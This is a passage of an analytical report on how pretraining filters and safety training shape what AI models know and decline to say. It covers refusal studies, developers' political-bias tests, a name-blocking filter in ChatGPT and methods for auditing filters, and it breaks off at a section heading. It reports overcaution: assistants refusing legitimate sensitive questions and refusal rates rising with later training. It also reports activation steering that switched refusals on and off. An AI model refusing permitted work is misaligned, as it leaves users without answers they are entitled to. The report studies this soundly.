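In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) compared models at different stages of training, and compared fixed answers with free ones. They gave 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index to 26 models, ranging from base versions to finished assistants such as GPT-5. They then compared the models' answers with 1.53 million human responses from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Twenty-nine of the questions dealt with subjects that safety training often targets, including homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance.

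The models had to answer with a number on the survey's scale. The researchers scored each answer as

accuracy = 1 − |model's answer − survey average| / length of the scale.

They also scored the refusals, using the probabilities the model assigned to possible first words. Take a question that asks how much people trust those of another religion, from 1 (completely) to 4 (not at all). Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to the start of a refusal and 1%, 2%, 5% and 2% to the four numbers. Ignoring the refusal and rescaling the rest gives an average of

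(1 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.02 + 3 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.02) / 0.10 = 2.8.

The Tunisian survey average was 2.9, so the answer the model didn't give would score 0.97.

Finished assistants refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the harmless ones. Across all the models, the hidden answers to sensitive questions averaged 0.718 in accuracy, compared with 0.690 for the answers the models gave freely. Zahraei and colleagues call this the "alignment veto", meaning that the model represents opinion in a country reasonably accurately but its later training stops it from expressing what it has learned.

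Results from successive versions of OLMo 3 32B, an open model, support this interpretation. The prompts asked the model to imagine being from the country in question.

| Stage of training | Sensitive questions refused | Accuracy of answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.5% | 0.48 |
| After training on example answers | 9.3% | 0.60 |
| After training on pairs of better and worse answers | 18.6% | 0.67 |
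| After final reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.67 |

The base model's figure probably reflects failures to produce a usable number more than refusals. From the second row on, refusals nearly quadrupled while accuracy rose slightly. All four versions share the same pretraining, so a pretraining filter can't explain the increase.

The team could also switch refusals on and off. In Llama 3.1, steering the activations along a direction associated with refusal moved the refusal rate from 0% to 100%, in tests of 20 questions each. In Tulu 3, they copied activations from a prompt about a country the model would discuss into a prompt about one it would not. This turned 42 of 48 refusals into answers, which suggests that the model was able to answer most of the questions it had refused.

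The claim that the hidden answers are better is less certain, because an answer near the middle of the scale can score well without any knowledge of the country. On the question about trust, a model that gave all four numbers equal probability would average 2.5 and score 0.87 for Tunisia. In their own check, the researchers found that the hidden answers contained only a weak signal about the particular country. When they widened the sensitive group to 222 questions, the average advantage of the hidden answers disappeared, although the overall distribution of those answers remained somewhat closer to the human one.

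The refusal rates also include some responses that answered the question. Human annotators read 500 responses that an automated judge had classed as refusals and found that 27% contained a substantive answer, often a number after a disclaimer. Correcting for this reduced the average gap in refusal rates between sensitive and harmless questions from 7.3 to 6.2 points across all 26 models.

A model that declines to state an opinion on a subject may still discuss it. On sensitive questions, the models refused 24.1% of English prompts that asked them to imagine being a citizen of the country, but only 17.6% of those that asked how an average citizen would respond. GPT-4o-mini, for example, declined the question about trust when playing a Tunisian but answered 3 when asked about Tunisians. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on sensitive questions and refused them slightly less often than harmless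 ones, so developers can apparently avoid many of these refusals.

#### Suppression and skewed representation

Zahraei and colleagues use refusal and accuracy together to diagnose what went wrong. If a model often refuses questions on a subject but is accurate when it does answer, it has probably learned the subject, and the refusals suppress what it learned. If it answers readily but inaccurately, its representation of the subject is skewed, and removing the refusals would not help.

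| Subject | Questions | Refused | Accuracy when answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ acceptance | 3 | 42% | 0.58 |
| Domestic violence | 3 | 27% | 0.84 |
| Gender equality | 8 | 22% | 0.58 |
| Religious tolerance | 6 | 21% | 0.67 |
| Social stigma | 2 | 12% | 0.48 |
| Racial and ethnic tolerance | 3 | 7% | 0.69 |

The researchers present LGBTQ+ questions as the typical case of suppression and gender equality as the typical case of skewed representation. But average accuracy is 0.58 for both, which doesn't support that contrast. Domestic violence fits the suppression pattern much better. When the researchers examined questions one by one, they classified two of the three LGBTQ+ questions as suppressed. The third may have pulled the average down, but three questions are too few to characterise a subject.

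Skewed representation is the failure a sensitive-category filter would be more likely to cause. If outsiders wrote most of the remaining text about a group, a model may confidently give the outsiders' view. But the study can't connect the poor answers on gender equality to any filter. The models may simply have been trained on far more English text about the region than text by the people who live there.

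### Developers' tests of political balance

One reason for developers to measure models' reluctance to discuss politics is a July 2025 US executive order that aims to keep "woke" AI out of government. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) mentions the order as background to OpenAI's testing.

OpenAI wrote about 500 questions for *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), five on each of 100 topics, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a valid reason. Refusals were rare, though OpenAI decides what counts as a valid reason to refuse. The bias that appeared was mostly personal opinions, one-sided coverage or charged language. OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01%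 of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT traffic has nothing to do with politics.

A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same request from opposite sides, such as one persuasive essay for a policy and one against it. A Claude model checks whether the two responses are equally thorough and helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refused. The refusal rate was 9% for Llama 4, 5% for Claude Opus 4.1, 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and almost zero for Grok 4.

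Refusals explain only part of the imbalance that the test found. Llama 4 scored 66% for even-handedness, while the two Claude models, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94 to 97%. Llama's refusals affected at most 18% of the pairs, and that many only if each refusal fell in a different pair. If the score is the share of pairs that passed, at least 16 points of Llama's 34-point shortfall from 100% must come from differences between the answers it gave.

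Differences in quality between a model's essays on opposing sides of a dispute matter more for pretraining filters than refusals do. If a filter had removed many of the arguments on one side, the model could still write both essays, but one might be less developed. A test that compares the two essays could detect this if the grader can recognise which arguments are missing, but a grader trained on similarly filtered text might not. Anthropic found that GPT-5 agreed with its Claude grader on 92% of even-handedness judgements, which makes favouritism by one company's model less likely but doesn't rule out gaps that both models share. The test also concentrated on American politics.

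Some reticence is intentional. Anthropic has trained Claude to discuss different perspectives on subjects such as abortion and gun control without giving its own opinion, and repeats this aim in Claude's system prompt, the instructions a product gives the model before each conversation. A user who asks for Claude's opinion on abortion may therefore get a balanced summary regardless of what the pretraining data contained.

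The 2026 versions of Anthropic's test show fewer refusals in its newer models. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), from April, gives even-handedness scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, reports that Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1% of the political prompts when tested without a system prompt, down from 5.1% for Mythos 5. Even-handedness rose from 94.9% to 98.3%, mainly because the model handled requests for political humour and persuasion more evenly. These figures aren't strictly comparable with those from 2025, when Anthropic tested Claude with a system prompt.

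### Health, elections, religion and unions

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights. The September system card also reports how often the model refused legitimate requests on sensitive subjects, with and without the system prompt of Anthropic's chat product:

| Legitimate requests | No system prompt | In the chat product |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 policy areas | 0% | 0.34% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0% | 0.45% |
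| Disordered eating | 0% | 0% |
| Elections | 0% | 0% |

The small rise in the first row can't come from pretraining, because only the instructions changed. The questions about disordered eating covered nutrition, treatment, recovery and body image. For elections, the company used 300 legitimate prompts based on real usage, such as requests for campaign material.

This model therefore almost never refuses ordinary questions about mental health or elections outright. But the developer decides which requests are legitimate, and in health that boundary can be debatable. In one test, the model declined to name a drug dose and then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades conservatively and counted many such responses as failures because of the procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use. A public health worker might consider the same detail useful. Anthropic also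 instructs the model in its chat product to avoid precise diet figures when a conversation shows signs of an eating disorder, so a missing calorie count there doesn't mean the model lacks the information.

A refusal rate also doesn't measure hedging. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic noted a tendency toward "over-elaborate refusals", though the model was much more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing views in political discussions. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic scored evasiveness on controversial subjects in simulated conversations and found it broadly similar to that of other recent models.

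Guardrails could add refusals that these tests don't measure. Anthropic measured the rates in the table without the extra classifiers it uses in production, which can end a conversation or pass it to a different model. These classifiers mainly target cybersecurity, biology and AI research, so a question about an infectious disease is more likely to trigger one than a question about a strike. The guardrails that Stranisci and colleagues tested flagged a lot of text that human readers would have kept, but other companies made those guardrails.

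Evidence on religion is thinner. The 21% refusal rate for religious tolerance comes from survey questions given to mostly small open models role-playing as citizens of Middle Eastern and North African countries, so it is a poor guide to how often a current assistant would decline to explain a doctrine or compare two churches. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a separate refusal rate for religion in the tests described here.

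The same tests include no separate figures on trade unions, although some of their political topics may well touch on labour law. Unions are also not among the subjects that Zahraei and colleagues expected safety training to target. An assistant will probably answer most questions about unions, so any damage from a pretraining filter would have to show up in the content of its answers.

### Names blocked in ChatGPT

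A guardrail that blocks a name to protect an individual can also block conversations that merely mention the name. In late 2024, users who asked ChatGPT "Who is David Mayer?" saw it begin an answer, delete the text and display an error message, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that the chat also ended if the name appeared anywhere in a prompt, and that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect.

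The pattern pointed to a filter outside the model. A model that had no information about David Mayer could have said so or made something up, and one trained to decline would normally have apologised. Users suspected that the block concerned David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family. According to ZME Science, ChatGPT would discuss him as "David de Rothschild" and failed only at the exact string "David Mayer". De Rothschild denied asking for his name to be removed.

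OpenAI first said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. The company later said that one of its tools had flagged the name David Mayer by mistake and that it had fixed the problem. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that several other names still produced the error and that OpenAI would not explain why. These reports date from December 2024, so they don't show whether those names are still blocked.

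Some of the names may have been blocked because of privacy or legal requests. Zittrain has spoken extensively about the "right to be forgotten", and Guido Scorza, whose name was also blocked, was a board member of Italy's data protection authority. A TechCrunch article quoted by Mind Matters speculated that each of these people might have asked for restrictions on information about them. OpenAI's first statement is compatible with this, but it did not confirm any individual request.

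Whatever the reason, the filter matched a string of characters rather than a person. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list, according to another report in the AI Incident Database (2024). Zittrain has written widely about AI and internet governance, so blocking his name also interfered with discussion of his published work. The output filters that the EDPB recommends could have the same fault if developers implement them as lists of names. Still, users could ask about internet governance without naming Zittrain, and OpenAI could lift the block on David Mayer within days, without retraining anything. Restoring a deleted part of the pretraining corpus would have been harder.

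### Silence or confident error

If a pretraining filter does remove knowledge, post-training largely determines whether users notice. A common way to score factual questions gives one point for a correct answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention. A model that is right with probability p then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

so it should answer only if p is above 50%. Suppose a filter lowers a model's chance of being right about a subject from 70% to 40%. If the model can judge its own reliability, it should start to abstain, and users will see more silence. If it remains as confident as before, it will keep answering and be wrong 60% of the time.

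Anthropic scored Mythos 5.1 on questions from 41 subject areas, without web search. It abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, so their net scores were nearly the same. Two models with similar knowledge can therefore differ in how often they decline to answer, and a rise in abstentions alone is not evidence of a gap in the training data.

Models known to lack knowledge of a subject have often made false statements about it, such as the one about bone cysts from Rathi and Radford's filtered models. Those models were much smaller than commercial assistants and had little of the training that teaches a model to admit ignorance, so their behaviour may exaggerate how often missing knowledge leads to errors. But a gap in pretraining can also indirectly make a model more reticent. Training to refuse health questions worked better on Rathi and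 Radford's model that was pretrained without medical tokens.

Web search can also hide gaps in a model's knowledge. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 92% and 95%, respectively, of test questions about the 2026 American midterm elections. An assistant with search may answer correctly about events that its pretraining didn't cover, so researchers have to turn search off to test what a filter removed.

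Pretraining filters probably account for little of the outright refusal that users encounter today. Refusals in OLMo 3 rose sharply while its pretraining stayed the same, GPT-5 is a capable assistant that can answer most sensitive survey questions, and an external tool was responsible for the blocked names. The filters could still do damage, but refusal tests are badly suited to finding it. If filtering removed every account of how a small union's hardship fund works, a model asked about the fund may still explain fluently how such funds usually operate, and a refusal test would count that answer as a success.

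## How to measure the effect of a given filter

A developer, or an outside auditor with access to the removed texts, could measure the effect of a sensitive-category filter by combining methods that researchers already use for other purposes. They would first have people label samples of removed and kept text to see how the filter changed the corpus. They would then train matched models and separately test their knowledge, stance and willingness to answer. Any developer can afford the labelling, but the training could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

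### Labelling samples of text

The labellers start with a random sample of the removed texts and decide whether each one reveals a special-category trait of an identifiable living person. The proportion that do is the estimated precision. To estimate a precision p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m² texts.

The invented union filter had a precision of about 8%. Estimating that to within 3 percentage points requires labelling 1.96² × 0.08 × 0.92 / 0.03², or about 314, removed texts, whether the filter removed 20,000 pages or 20 million. The required sample is largest when precision is 50%. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a precision of 44% for O'Brien and colleagues' hazardous-biology classifier, which would take about 1,050 texts to estimate equally closely. Each combination of subject and language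 also needs its own sample, so four subjects in three languages, each with a precision near 8%, would require nearly 3,800 labels.

Recall is harder to estimate because the texts a filter misses are rare among those it keeps. The union filter missed 200 sensitive pages out of 78,600 kept pages, or 0.25%, so a random sample of 314 kept pages would contain fewer than one on average. Estimating that rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 9,600 labels and put recall between 87% and 94%. An auditor can label fewer pages by sampling more heavily from those that scored just below the classifier's threshold and weighting the results to compensate. Low-scoring pages still need some chance of selection, or the audit will miss the same disclosures as the filter.

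Measuring retention takes less manual work. A subject classifier can sort the whole corpus before and after filtering, and the auditor needs to check only a sample of its labels. The classifier should also separate first-person accounts from news reports and reference text, since a filter could keep 78.6% of the pages about unions while removing nearly everything that members wrote. The auditor should count tokens as well as pages, because removed pages can be much longer than average, as they were with C4's blocklist.

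The labellers can also record whether each text is favourable to its subject, which the published corpus audits did not do. With 314 kept and 314 removed texts, they could estimate the bias of −4.3 points in the earlier union example to within about 1.6 points. They could therefore learn from a few days of reading, before anyone trained a model, whether the filter had biased the corpus.

### Four matched models

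Comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one shows the total effect of the filter but not its cause. The filtered model is trained on less text overall, less text on some subjects, and a different selection of text on those subjects. Training two more models can separate these effects. For one, the developer removes as much text as the filter did, but at random from the whole corpus. For the other, the developer removes text at random within each subject, at the same rate as the filter did for that subject. All four models train for the same number of tokens, repeating text where necessary.

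The table shows what the results might look like if the filter removed 2% of the corpus but 21.4% of the text about unions. The numbers in the last two columns are invented. They give the prediction loss on union texts that none of the models trained on, and the share of texts favourable to unions when the models continue neutral openings about them.

| Model | Union text kept | Loss on union texts | Favourable continuations |
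|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% | 2.50 | 58% |
| Random removal overall | 98% | 2.50 | 58% |
| Random removal within subjects | 78.6% | 2.52 | 58% |
| Filtered | 78.6% | 2.57 | 54% |

In this example, the filter raises the loss by 0.07. Having less text about unions accounts for 0.02, the difference between the two random-removal models. The remaining 0.05 is the difference between the filtered model and the one with random removal within subjects. Both were trained on the same amount of union text, so this part of the increase comes from which texts the filter removed, as does the entire change in stance. A developer who saw this result should make the filter more selective rather than crawl more pages.

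The split depends on how finely the auditor divides the subjects. If "accounts by union members" were its own subject, random removal within subjects would delete those accounts at the same rate as the filter, and much of the 0.05 would count as an effect of having less text. The auditor should therefore choose the list of subjects before seeing any results.

Random removal is an important control because the choice of text doesn't always explain an improvement. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a filter that deleted 244 of 1,000 fine-tuning examples to prevent bad behaviour. On two models, the filter worked better than deleting 244 examples at random. On GPT-4.1, random deletion worked better, both against the filter's original selection and against a second, independent one. Without the control, researchers could have attributed the improvement on GPT-4.1 to the filter's choice of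 examples.

### Repeated runs

Chance differences between training runs can hide the effect of a filter. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models on 25 corpora with three random seeds each. With one billion parameters, accuracy on most tests varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points for some corpora. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ when the standard deviation between runs is σ, an auditor needs roughly

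16 × σ² / δ² runs of each model.

With a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a four-point difference takes four runs of each model, and detecting a one-point difference takes 64. The results of Kandpal and colleagues suggested an effect of about one point for a filter that keeps 78.6% of the text on a subject, so detecting it with an accuracy test could require 256 training runs across the four models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gives similar estimates for fine-tuning, with about 11 seeds per condition for an effect of 6.3 points and 40 for one of 3.2. After repeating one configuration with three seeds, its researchers had to abandon five conclusions they had already written down.

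Prediction loss varies much less between runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.008 for a 300-million-parameter model. With that much variation, a researcher could detect a difference of roughly 0.02 from three runs of each model, although loss on a single subject may vary more than overall loss.

The auditor should publish the result of every run as well as the averages. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) studied 50 runs of small models and found that training was mostly consistent, with some outliers. Evidence of a filter's effect is clearest when the scores with and without the filter don't overlap. In tests of a web-cleaning method, *ReScraper* (2026) reports five runs on each of two corpora, and the worst run on one corpus scored higher than the best run on the other.

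The models with random removal also need repeats with different random draws, since each draw deletes different texts. In one comparison of 3.3-billion-parameter models in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), scores varied more across random selections of texts (standard deviation 0.45) than across training seeds (0.09).

### Cheaper experiments

Three runs of each of the four models would cost $420,000 at the $35,000 per run that Tice and colleagues paid. A large developer can afford that, but most outside auditors can't and would have to use smaller models.

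Small models are a reasonable guide to which of two corpora is better overall. Magnusson and colleagues found that comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better corpus for a one-billion-parameter model about 80% of the time. Extrapolating from several small sizes was no more efficient. On several tests, small experiments were more informative when they measured the probability a model gave the correct answer instead of whether it chose that answer. But a filter audit has to estimate the size of a loss on one subject, which is harder than choosing the better corpus. Experiments with small models also tend to miss the loss of rare facts.

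Training settings can reverse the result of a comparison. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a corpus, one with duplicates removed more strictly than the other. Slightly increasing the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters, changed which version produced the better model. Rankings obtained at very low learning rates matched those from larger, carefully tuned models much better. Wang and colleagues therefore object to comparing corpora under one fixed configuration. An auditor still needs identical settings for both models to isolate the filter's effect, but could repeat the comparison at a much lower learning rate to see whether the result holds.

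Another way to save money is to run several experiments at once. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) put ten experiments into a single training run by altering 1.8% of the text. They reproduced five earlier findings and detected only negligible interactions between the experiments. An auditor could similarly make a long list of illnesses, churches and unions, choose half at random, and filter only the text about those. If the model knew less about the filtered half, the filter would be the likely cause. This would work better for measuring knowledge of individual organisations or diseases than for measuring general attitudes, since a model's view of one union probably depends partly on what it reads about others.

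In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models at two sizes, one and eight billion parameters. In each pair, one model was trained on ordinary text and the other on the same text with added passages, including biographies and human rights cases. The researchers chose at random how often each passage appeared, from never to 256 times. An auditor could use the same method to test a filter by inventing unions, adding a randomly chosen number of members' accounts and press reports about each, and then running the filter. The auditor would know exactly how many texts contained each fact before and after filtering.

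### Knowledge of a subject

The most sensitive test of a model's knowledge is how well it predicts unfiltered text. Before running the filter, the auditor sets aside test texts on each subject and removes any copies from the training data. The test texts must be unfiltered because a filtered test set would contain few of the texts the model had missed. The loss for a subject is the average of −log p over all the tokens in its test texts, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token. The auditor should also report separate losses for members' accounts and press reports.

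Shilov and colleagues used loss by subject to test ways of removing biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. One filter removed only biology articles, and a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They measured loss on biology, on neighbouring subjects and on everything else, which showed how much each filter harmed performance outside its target. For their own removal method, they also examined individual tokens to check that the higher average loss did not come from a few extreme errors. That check would be useful for a privacy filter too, because a model trained on fewer names will predict names badly even if it has learned the subject.

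Loss doesn't show whether a model can answer a question, so the auditor also needs factual questions. A script can count the documents relevant to each fact in the unfiltered corpus, as Kandpal and colleagues did, then count them again after filtering. Comparing accuracy on rarer and more common facts would show whether the filter mainly affected facts with few sources. Some questions should come from the removed texts, such as how to apply to a particular union's hardship fund.

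A filtered model could also do worse on a test because it has had less practice with the format. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training their filtered and unfiltered models on practice questions. The filtered model still did significantly worse on hazardous biology, so they concluded that it lacked the knowledge.

#### Why broad benchmarks miss local losses

A general knowledge test covers so many subjects that a large loss in one can barely change the overall score. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions concern trade unions, and a filter lowers accuracy on those from 60% to 40%. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, well within the variation between runs that Magnusson and colleagues found. A test with no questions on unions would not detect the loss. Even the score on the 20 union questions would be imprecise, because the model gets only four more of them wrong.

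A better test has several hundred questions on each filtered subject and more on neighbouring subjects. *RippleBench* (2025) contains about 353,000 questions arranged by their distance in meaning from a removed topic. It was built to study unlearning, but the same design could show how far the damage from a filter spreads, for example from union membership to labour law and economic history. Tests of stereotypes such as StereoSet have a similar weakness, and Zheng and colleagues found that standard benchmarks often missed side effects on untargeted groups.

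### Why stance is hard to measure

A model's position on a contested question can change with the wording. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, showed this with the political compass test, which Feng and colleagues had used to study partisan training text. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" on the statement, but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten such wordings, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral 7B, a small open model, did so on 14. On the test's map of political positions, changing the wording moved each model further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

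The test also has no neutral option. Of the twelve earlier studies the researchers reviewed, ten pressed models to choose one of the four answers. Without that pressure, even the most compliant of ten models failed to give a valid answer about a quarter of the time. When the researchers asked for a short essay or blog post instead, GPT-3.5 and Mistral switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on about a third of the statements, and never the other way round. A tendency to agree with whatever the question proposes may partly explain the switch. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) adds open-ended questions to its multiple-choice ones because of that tendency.

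Newer models have the same problem. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the political compass test to eight newer open models in 300 configurations each, varying the language, wording and order of the answers. They calculated that a model that always picked the first answer would score 4.36 out of 10 toward authoritarianism, whatever it had learned about politics. Averaging over different answer orders removes this error, but it also places a model that ignores the question in the political centre. This happened with the smallest model, which has one billion parameters.

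#### Comparing models with public opinion

Opinion polls offer a more direct comparison with what people think. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built the OpinionQA dataset from 1,498 questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans. They compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For a question with N ordered answers, their score is

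1 − D / (N − 1),

where D is the average number of steps along the answer scale needed to turn one distribution into the other. Identical distributions score 1. The models that companies had tuned with human feedback were closer to the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people than the base models were.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, showed how such scores can mislead. They gave questions from a US census survey to 43 models and found that the answers depended heavily on the order and labels of the choices, with models particularly favoring the letter A. Averaged over different orders, the base models' answers were close to random. A model that guesses seems to represent whichever group's answers are most evenly divided.

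Random guessing could easily distort a filter audit that scores how closely a model's answers match each group's. Suppose the public splits evenly among four answers to a question about strikes, while 70% of union members choose the first answer and 10% choose each of the others. A model that guesses scores 1.0 for the public and 0.7 for union members. If a filter removed so much text that the model began to guess, its answers would appear to move from the members' opinion toward the public's, though it had only become less informed.

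#### Writing tasks and realistic prompts

Many newer tests judge what a model writes. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) combines 212 political issues with 3,916 templates taken from real requests, such as "write a blog about" an issue. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative version, making about 2.5 million prompts. Another model rates each response on a five-point scale from entirely favourable to entirely critical, with a separate category for refusals. On more than 70% of the issues, each model tested took one stance in at least half of its responses to neutral prompts. The models' stances were also very similar, so the effect of a single filter may be small and hard to detect.

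The wording of a prompt can create a stance even when the task is realistic. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared templates with prompts that a language model had written to resemble real ones. It rated GPT 5.4 mini's responses from −2 to 2, with negative scores meaning support for urgent climate action. On neutral requests for information about climate change, the average was −1.63 with templates and −0.39 with the more natural prompts. The templates asked about "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which apparently led the model to treat the problem as serious.

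An audit can partly avoid this problem by giving all four models the same prompts and reporting only the differences between them. A leading question that pushes every model equally won't affect those differences, but a model trained on less text about unions could be easier to lead. The auditor should therefore repeat the comparison with several kinds of prompt. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) uses five direct questions and two open-ended tasks for each political post. The auditor should also vary the language of the prompts. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) found that on disputes between countries, models tended to favour the side whose language the prompt used.

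An auditor can give a base model neutral openings instead of requests, collect many continuations, and have people or a model classify the attitude of each. If models do the classifying, several from different developers are better than one, because a single classifier could have the same gaps the auditor is looking for. Chalkidis used three, from China, Europe and the United States.

### Willingness to answer, before and after post-training

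The auditor should score refusals separately from stance. Santurkar and colleagues did this by removing the refusal option from the answer scale and measuring its probability separately. If refusals counted as neutral answers, a model that became more reluctant to discuss unions would look more moderate about them. The auditor should also count wrong answers separately from admissions of ignorance.

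The auditor should then give all four models identical post-training and repeat the tests. The results before post-training show how the filter changed the base models, and the results afterwards show how much of that change users would notice. Post-training can shrink the effect considerably, as it did in Tice and colleagues' experiment. If the filtered assistant refuses more often than the unfiltered one after the same post-training, the filter contributed to the refusals, even though post-training taught the models to refuse. The auditor should run these tests first without web search or guardrails, and then on the complete product.

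### When the corpus is closed

Outsiders usually don't have the removed texts or the money to train four models. If the developer publishes its filter, outsiders can still run it on a public crawl and label the results. This measures the filter's precision and retention on the public text, but not its effect on the developer's model.

Training-data attribution can add evidence about why removed text might matter. It estimates how much each training text contributed to a particular answer. One approach starts from the training step itself. If a model takes a small step of size η on a text z, its loss on an answer a changes by approximately

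−η × (gradient of the loss on a) · (gradient of the loss on z).

The gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest. When the gradient for *z* points in a similar direction to the gradient for *a*, training on *z* raises the probability of *a*. According to Bordt and Pawelczyk, attribution methods traditionally required retraining tens to thousands of models, but newer ones work on large language models without retraining.

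An auditor with an open model and its public corpus could find the texts that contribute most to the model's answers about hardship funds and check how many of them a filter would remove. If most were members' accounts that the filter flags, the filter would probably weaken those answers. This is only a prediction, since other texts might make up for the missing ones, and it is most reliable for small changes. It also can't show what happened in a commercial model.

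Successive releases of a commercial model offer more direct but weaker evidence. If a company announces a new filter, outsiders can compare the models from before and after. Developers usually change much else at the same time, so the comparison needs a control subject that the filter should not affect. Suppose accuracy on union questions rises from 60% to 63%, while accuracy on equally difficult questions about consumer associations rises from 60% to 68%. Knowledge about unions has then fallen behind by

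(63 − 60) − (68 − 60) = −5 points.

This would be a reason to ask the company for its retention rates, but it wouldn't prove that the filter caused the gap. New data sources or different post-training could also have favoured consumer associations. The comparison would be more convincing if the two subjects had improved at the same rate over several earlier releases.

Membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data, could test more directly whether members' accounts are missing. Its results can easily be wrong, because texts in the corpus often differ from other texts in date, style or subject. Wei and colleagues inserted passages at random into their models' training data and published the list, and they recommend using these models to check such methods. An auditor could first measure a method's error rate on those models, then apply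 it to a commercial model that outputs the probabilities it assigns to text.

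## Ways to protect individuals while keeping the subject

Deleting a page is the simplest way to keep a sensitive fact out of training, but a developer can also edit the page, replace it with other text, or have the finished assistant look the subject up when a user asks. An invented forum post illustrates the options:

> My name is Joan Pell, and I've been a dialysis nurse at St Bride's in Northmere for eleven years. I joined the union in March, after managers cut the night shift from four nurses to three. Our rep showed us how to log every unsafe shift. In June we took the log to the board, and they gave us the fourth nurse back.

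The first two sentences reveal a named person's union membership. The rest explains how nurses won a staffing dispute.

| Remedy | Text left for training |
|---|---|
| Deletion | None |
| Name replacement | "My name is Clare Dunn, and I've been a dialysis nurse at St Bride's in Northmere for eleven years. I joined the union in March…" (the rest is unchanged) |
| Masking the revealing words | "My name is Joan Pell… I ___ in March, after managers cut the night shift from four nurses to three. ___ showed us how to log every unsafe shift…" |
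| Synthetic rewriting | "After a hospital reduced night staffing, a nurse joined a union. Staff recorded unsafe shifts, and the hospital later reversed the cut." |
| Curated replacement | "The hospital has agreed to restore a fourth nurse to night shifts after union members presented records of unsafe staffing." (a local news report) |

Deletion gives the strongest protection if the filter finds every copy of the post, but the model then learns nothing from it. Curated replacement protects Pell equally well, and the model can still learn that the records worked, though not why Pell joined or who taught the nurses to keep a log. Replacement fails if nobody else wrote about the dispute.

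Researchers do not appear to have tested replacing personal accounts with curated material, and related evidence is mixed. Fan and colleagues' models still had knowledge of widely reported news when trained without the publishers' own pages. But Longpre and colleagues' model had less biomedical knowledge when trained without general web pages, even though its training data still included the medical journals.

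### Replacing names or masking traits

Software can find names and replace each one with a placeholder or another realistic name. The EDPB suggests training on placeholders as one way to limit direct identification. The model can't learn to associate Joan Pell with a union, but it can learn almost everything else in the post. A realistic substitute such as Clare Dunn may match a real person, if a nurse by that name works in Northmere.

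Large numbers of placeholders might affect what a model learns about names. *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification* (2025) examined a popular collection of hospital notes in which masked words make up 6% of the text. It hypothesized that models trained on such notes see too little variety where names should be, so it compared them with models trained on the same notes with realistic substitutes for the masked words.

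Masking the trait, unlike replacing the name, keeps the person and loses the subject. The model would read that Pell works at St Bride's but not that a union helped her. A reader could probably still guess the missing words. Masking a whole subject can also damage knowledge more than deletion does, as Rathi and Radford found when they removed medical words from the training text. A privacy filter should mask only words that describe an identifiable person, but it would have to identify those words correctly on every page.

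### Identification from context

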